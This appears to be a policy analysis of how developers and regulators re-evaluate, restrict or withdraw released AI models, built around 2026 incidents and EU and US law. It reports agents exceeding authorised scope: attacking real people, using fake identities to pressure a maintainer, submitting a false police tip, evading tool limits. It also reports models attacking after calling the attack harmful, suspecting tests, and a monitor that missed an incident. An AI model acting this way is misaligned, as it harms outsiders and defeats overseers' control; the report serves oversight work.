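UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the second incident, which happened during a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

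This went on from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

A release test can easily miss such behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in this exercise is about 3%, a test of 20 runs would miss the behaviour more than half the time.

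UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Two months later, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, now with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic already offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. It also reports that Mythos 5 lacks the filters built into Fable 5, the version for general use. If so, Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers than on blocking what the model does. That works against malicious users, but it doesn't help much when a trustworthy user sets a hard task and the model itself oversteps.

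### Haiku 4.5's false tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, in which Claude models had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted data and evaded limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these actions had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than its earlier incidents.

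One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and less capable model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had the model invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

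Filling in a web form takes little capability, so a capability threshold is a poor guide to this kind of risk. Anthropic's rules for analyses between Risk Reports are also unlikely to cover an old, small model, regardless of what it does on a police website. A trigger for re-evaluating such models would have to depend on their tools and permissions. For instance, a company could re-test a model before first letting it submit forms on live sites.

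Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but this restriction does not apply to customers who connect Haiku 4.5 to the web. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. That should help later models, but it does not change the Haiku 4.5 snapshot that customers already use.

| Incident | Who noticed | Delay | Follow-up on the models | Public access |
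|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert; nearly 8 weeks from the first signs | OpenAI shut down the prototype and built a new test of the behaviour | No restriction announced on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | AISI | Up to 3 days | AISI and Anthropic re-tested it and compared newer models | Already by invitation only |
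| Claude on real websites, including Haiku 4.5's false tip | Anthropic | 81 days until the Philadelphia police knew | Anthropic announced changes to its training | No change reported for Haiku 4.5 |

### Re-testing in simulations

The most thorough re-tests were of Mythos 5. Anthropic had found four incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that a partner had accidentally left connected to the internet. It then simulated parts of these incidents and tested several models on them. In one exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

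Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Impossible tasks were a factor at OpenAI too. Its exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Both companies now test or train models specifically on tasks of this kind.

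AISI examined why Mythos 5 had continued. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. In the simulation, it still attacked in every run with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

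So a company can't find out how an agent will behave just by asking it. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, also often attacked after saying, based on the same evidence, that an attack would harm real people. For some of them, this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

Opus 5.5 never attacked in this experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected a test more often. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. Anthropic had a related difficulty, since its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the fall from 80% to 30% would carry over to real systems.

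These re-tests are better evidence that a model has a fault than that the fault has been fixed. AISI recommends taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, partly because some models also write this in real use. Mythos 5 wrote it about a real person during the original incident.

If the improvement is real, Anthropic can respond fairly easily by moving Mythos 5's customers to Mythos 5.1. But newer models aren't always better in this respect. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a pre-release test, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the model's filters for the test, and OpenAI released the model with safeguards in place.

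### Incidents as triggers

A rule that requires re-evaluation after an incident takes effect only once someone notices the incident. The Philadelphia police did not hear about the false tip for 81 days, which is nearly the three-month minimum between Anthropic's Risk Reports, so an incident trigger would hardly have led to re-evaluation sooner than the regular schedule. Anthropic found one of its four hacking incidents in August, seven months after it happened in January. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

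Critics focused on these delays. The Philadelphia police complained that they had heard nothing for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*) and called the delay "unacceptable" (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*). *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing pressure on OpenAI to explain itself. OpenAI released its full technical report 36 days after it first admitted involvement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the missed warnings, and OpenAI has conceded that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

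The companies mostly stressed how little damage had followed. Anthropic said this about the websites, and OpenAI said that its customers' data and products were unaffected, though it also called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". But low damage is weak evidence that slow detection is acceptable, because it was partly due to luck and other people's caution. A spam label stopped the false tip and a careful maintainer stopped the malicious code, and neither company controlled those defences.

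A developer that discloses an incident quickly may also have to correct its first explanation. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three hacking incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. By 9 September, after further experiments, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own earlier claims had been too strong. Still, publishing early and correcting the account later seems better than waiting, because the people affected need to know that something happened well before anyone can explain why.

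Most of the reforms are meant to alert people sooner when a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But such monitors can fail. One that Anthropic tried would have missed Mythos 5's most serious incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

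Under another change at OpenAI, staff should now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had traced the alert to the tests but let them continue. The new rule makes sense for research, where a needless pause loses some computing time, but a company could hardly apply it to a product with millions of users.

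When a released model has a serious incident in testing, its developer should at least promptly review the model as customers use it, with their tools and safeguards. OpenAI did part of this by measuring the effect of ChatGPT's normal set-up, and Anthropic did part by checking which of its product filters would have stopped its own incidents. Neither had committed in advance to restricting access if it found a particular result.

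Companies can cut off access quickly when they have to. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

### Why OpenAI could stop GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped one model in September, before customers had it. Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

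The second of these faults resembles what GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 did in July. Safeguards can't fully explain why OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model would presumably have had safeguards too. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse, but the two decisions also started from different defaults. A company holds back a new model until it is satisfied with it, but keeps a released model on sale until somebody makes a strong enough case against it. Mixed evidence, such as results from a simulation that the model may have recognised, tends not to change whether a model is on sale.

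Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also took nothing away from customers, who could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost some time but released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger thezvi noted. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, would have broken customers' software, and people with claims against the company might have treated the withdrawal as an admission.

Bad results don't always stop a model even before release, as AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra show. That model was a large advance in ability, so delaying it would probably have hurt OpenAI more than delaying an update did. A company could treat released and unreleased models more alike by applying its current release standard to the models it already sells. After a serious incident, it would ask whether it would release the same model today. If not, it would have to restrict the model or publish its reasons for leaving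 access unchanged.

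## European powers to evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to do about the models they had released. In the European Union, companies no longer have the final say. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand information about a model on the European market, test the model, and tell its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office.

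The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### The steps in the AI Act

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists what the provider of such a model must do. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against cyberattack. The duty to assess risks covers those that come from people using the model, so it continues after release. But the article doesn't fix how often a provider must test again.

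If the Commission doubts that a released model is safe, it can take the steps in this table. The table follows the Commission's online text of Articles 90 to 93 and 101.

| Article | Condition | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Expert panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk group | Panel alerts the AI Office, which may use the powers below |
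| 91 | Commission needs information to check compliance | Commission demands documents and answers by a deadline |
| 92 | Those answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | AI Office or independent experts test the model |
| 93 | Commission finds a measure "necessary and appropriate" | Commission requests compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
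| 101 | Provider breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence | Commission fines it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that an alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes if every seat is filled. The panel must give the facts and reasons behind an alert. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert and can act without one.

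Before testing a model, the AI Office must consult the Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives testers access that can include the weights, the source code and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. That should make it harder for a company to learn the test questions and train its model on them, though the model might still detect that it is being tested.

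Under Article 93, the Commission can demand mitigation, such as better filters, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission needs less evidence to withdraw a model than to demand a new filter. A court might well read the evaluation requirement into both clauses, since that difference would be hard to defend as proportionate. The compliance clause covers duties such as documentation and copyright but omits the safety duties in Article 55, so the Commission would have to deal with a breach of those through one of the other clauses or a fine.

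The Act calls all these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

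Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The official text sets the same maximum of 3% of turnover for every kind of breach, although Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access. The Commission can reopen a case it closed without a fine if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

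The implementing regulation lets the Commission order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence, on first examination, points to a breach of the Act. The Commission therefore couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose provider has followed every rule. A company might also challenge the power itself, because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures but doesn't mention emergency bans on models.

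### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

European law distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawal as a measure meant to stop a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as a measure meant to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it.

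These definitions cover AI systems. The Act does not define withdrawal or recall for models, although Article 93 allows the Commission to request either. If the same meanings apply, a company withdraws a hosted model by closing it to new customers and recalls it by cutting off existing ones. Ending all access, which is what "withdrawal" usually means in discussions of AI safety, would involve both.

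A recall only has to aim to disable the product, so the Commission could ask a company to recall an open-weight model even though nobody can retrieve every copy. The company might comply by taking down its download page, warning known users and asking other hosts to remove the files.

The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office stronger powers over some complete systems. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would normally include ChatGPT (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It can inspect offices in the EU, order corrective action and impose daily penalties until the company complies. However, these powers are for enforcing the Act's rules for systems, and most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later.

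### Older models have until 2027

Providers have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under a provision reproduced by activeMind.legal.

Because of the grace period, the rules leave out some of the models that have caused the most concern. GPT-4o, for example, came out before the cut-off, and OpenAI plans to shut down its last main API snapshots more than six months before the deadline. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so it had no grace period. An older model isn't necessarily safer, and its tests are more likely to be out of date, but the delay gives companies time to document models they built before the rules existed.

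### When the Code requires a new report

The Code of Practice specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Signing it is voluntary, though providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The Commission's FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, notes that most of the relevant providers have signed.

Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. The Code gives these examples:

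- One of the conditions that the provider itself said would invalidate its reasoning has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time.
- People use the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
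- Evaluation methods have improved materially, or other developments suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

The Code's requirement is broader than Anthropic's current policy, which wouldn't require an early analysis if an outside programmer's software made an old Claude model more dangerous. Under the Code, Anthropic would probably have to update the model's report once it knew about the software, even if no incident had occurred and Anthropic had changed nothing.

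The main weakness is that the provider decides what is "material" and, unless it made the change itself, only has to finish within a "reasonable" time. For example, if a university team finds a dangerous new use for an unchanged model, the Code sets no fixed deadline.

Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which provides some protection when providers don't notice changes in a model. They can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

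The first exception could undo much of the benefit. Re-testing an unchanged model is meant to find abilities that earlier tests missed, but a company might argue that a snapshot with the same weights and tools has not changed and so needs no update. The Code doesn't seem to specify whether a newly discovered ability counts as a change. The AI Office could address this by requiring companies to run some new tests before relying on the exception.

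artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes other safeguards. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they have set in advance, for example after a certain time or when they give more people access. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. If a risk becomes unacceptable, or may soon do so, the provider must take suitable action, such as restricting the model or withdrawing it.

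### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code sets precise deadlines for serious incidents. They run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Consequence of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

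The provider then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A deadline of this kind speeds up disclosure but does little to help detect incidents. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. If the break-in counts as a serious breach and OpenAI learned of it on 19 July, the first report was due by 24 July, nearly two weeks after the break-in. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

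### The one-third rule for modified models

The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model, and so responsible for it, if the changes used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

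Suppose training a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that modified it would become a provider only if the modification used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For this model, that would be less than 6 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the threshold, but it could be enough to remove the model's safety training.

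New agent software, tools and extra time to work on each problem use no training compute, so the rule does not cover them. A company could use them to make a model far more dangerous without becoming its provider.

The rule is practical because thousands of small companies adapt existing models, and few of them could carry out a systemic-risk assessment for every adjustment. The original provider keeps its duties. If it trains its model further, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model, and the Code's update rules apply however little compute it used. The gap in the rule matters most for models with open weights, because the original provider can't stop others from modifying and republishing them.

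### One model through the whole process

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron in March 2026. In its Model Report, the company concludes that Heron can't help a novice make a nerve agent, because it failed all the relevant planning tests. On 1 September, an outside programmer publishes new AI agent software, and a university team finds that Heron passes most of those tests when it runs with the software.

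The company has signed the Code, so it should reassess Heron and update the report. It decides that the university's tests are unrealistic and does nothing. On 1 October, the expert panel votes to alert the AI Office. Two weeks later, the Commission demands the company's test results and gives it three weeks to answer. The company sends its results from March.

The AI Office finds them insufficient, consults the Board, and demands access on 19 November. It asks for the exact snapshot that customers use, because outsiders have no reliable way to match a deployed model to its safety evaluation. It also asks for a version without safety training. The company takes a week to provide access. Experts then spend a month testing Heron with the new software and confirm the university's findings.

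The Commission can now demand mitigation because it has the serious concern required. In the dialogue that follows, the company offers to strengthen its filters and let only vetted customers use Heron as an agent. The Commission makes these commitments binding on 16 January, four and a half months after the software appeared.

If the company refused, the Commission could request a restriction or withdrawal. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives providers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety. These normally include at least ten working days to respond. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for ignoring the request.

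Most of these intervals are guesses, and the AI Office could move faster. It could skip the information request because it was investigating a systemic risk. It could also order Heron off the market in October as an emergency measure if the company's failure to reassess the model looked like a breach of Article 55. That would be harder if the company had re-tested Heron promptly and honestly reached a different conclusion.

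### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has begun requesting information from providers, but by early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced a formal evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers. The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September and that they went to more than 30 companies.

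The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 amendments, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 gives no such option for requests about models, so the recipients probably have to answer.

The incidents involving agents led the Commission to publicly mention its strongest powers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman who warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had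 found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Insufficient information is also one of the conditions for an evaluation under Article 92, but the article refers to information gathered through formal requests.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, which could exempt the OpenAI prototype that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission has a stronger case for investigating the released models than the prototype.

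The AI Office may also struggle to find enough staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size could hardly re-test every important model twice a year, so the office will depend heavily on companies' reports, outside experts and complaints. It has opened channels for the public, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. The Commission still describes informal compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice".

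### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Other regulators have acted much faster, under laws that don't require them to assess how dangerous a model is. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It was concerned about a recent data leak, and objected that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about that training and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately.

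In April, the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published more information, let people object to its use of their data for training, and added an age check for Italian users. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

The order worked as a suspension. It stopped the service within days, listed what OpenAI had to fix, and ended when OpenAI had made enough progress. But the Garante had not asked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and OpenAI didn't have to make the model safer in those respects to restore the service.

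The Chinese company DeepSeek was less cooperative when the Garante asked it in January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so people in Italy could still run it on their own computers or use it through another host. The order addressed DeepSeek's handling of data, so it didn't affect people running R1 on their own computers, who send the company no data.

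### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, regulators responded to the many sexualised images being made with Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. Users were asking it to undress people in photographs, and some of the images appeared to show children. On 9 January, X limited the image tool in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This did little for the victims, since anyone who paid could still make such images.

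Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account on the network to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February. On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

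Grok stayed on the market with a restricted image tool. The regulators could act quickly because public evidence showed what the tool could do, without special tests. A model that could help someone build a weapon might leave no such evidence before an attack, so the AI Office's power to test a model would matter most in that case.

EU lawmakers have since amended the AI Act to cover this kind of image generation too. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest social networks, so it could itself order Grok's withdrawal if its safeguards failed again.

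## American law: disclosure duties and proposals for a power to block

The United States has no equivalent of the EU AI Office's powers. No agency approves an AI model before release, so none can withdraw approval later, as the Food and Drug Administration can with a drug. California requires developers to disclose certain risks and incidents, and New York will from January 2027. A bill before Congress would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

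### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

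| Event | What a large developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys a new or substantially modified model | Publish a report that summarises its risk assessments | At or before deployment |
| It materially changes its framework | Publish the new text and a justification | 30 days |
| It discovers a critical safety incident | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
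| The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| It assesses catastrophic risks from using models internally | Send the state a summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

For a model already on sale, the law requires a new report only if the developer substantially modifies it. Each company's framework describes how the company decides what counts as substantial. If an outside programmer's software made an old Claude model better at planning a chemical attack, the law wouldn't require a new report. The law sets a regular schedule for reporting risks only for models in internal use.

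The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. When Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, it deceived an outsider and hurt nobody, so Anthropic probably had no duty under this law to report the episode.

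SB 53 doesn't let California order a company to re-test, restrict or withdraw a model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, whereas the company in the Heron example could have faced an EU fine of €600 million. But breaking the company's own framework counts as a violation, so if a framework promised new tests every six months, the attorney general could enforce that promise with a fine. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can rewrite a framework if they publish a justification, and Zhu points out that the justification need not list the changes.

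An analysis for the California Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. They adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum for later violations is $3 million.

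MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version of the act leaves out third-party audits but keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. It isn't yet clear whether those rules could require a company to re-test a released model, let alone withdraw it.

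### Re-assessment under the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies meet these thresholds. Each would have to retain an independent evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks, and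 would report at least every six months.

The evaluator would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, whether because of new information, newly apparent abilities or changes to a model. This could cover the old Claude model with better software, even though Anthropic had changed nothing. The company would then have a week to say how it would fix the problem, and the evaluator would have another week to judge its plan. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

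This is a better trigger than California's, because someone outside the company decides whether the old conclusion still holds. But the seven days start only when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, and the bill sets no deadline for looking into new evidence. Companies would also choose their own evaluators, who might be lenient to keep the work. To discourage this, Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

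A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred, which is sooner than California requires. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. If OpenAI lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face incident and had reason to believe so by 19 July, its report would have been due by 22 July, two days before the EU's deadline.

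Another weakness of the bill is that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even though better elicitation and more efficient training let smaller models do more. The evaluations would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an evaluator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to set up the office responsible for this work.

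### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without waiting for the evaluators, by issuing a provisional order after a preliminary determination that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too immediate.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, and it takes effect at once. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it waits until the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. At that hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order by then, with written findings. A final order issued on 15 April lasts 90 days, until 14 July, and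 the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.

An order could cover a model already on sale, in whole or in part. The Secretary could bar certain users or uses, or allow the model to run only with a particular filter. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would extend to fine-tuned and compressed versions, and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with it, but apparently not someone who had already downloaded the weights and was acting independently. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

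The standard of evidence may be lower than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so on a literal reading the risk has to exist now, but the catastrophe doesn't have to be close. A model with inadequate safeguards and a demonstrated ability to help make nerve agents might qualify even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. However, a court might read "imminent" more strictly.

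### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main provisions, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. The two bills use about the same scale of harm but differ on who would decide.

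| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| What the government must show | Adequate evidence of a present or impending catastrophic risk, at a hearing after the order | A foreseeable, imminent risk, before the order |
| When an order takes effect | As soon as the company receives it | After the court rules |
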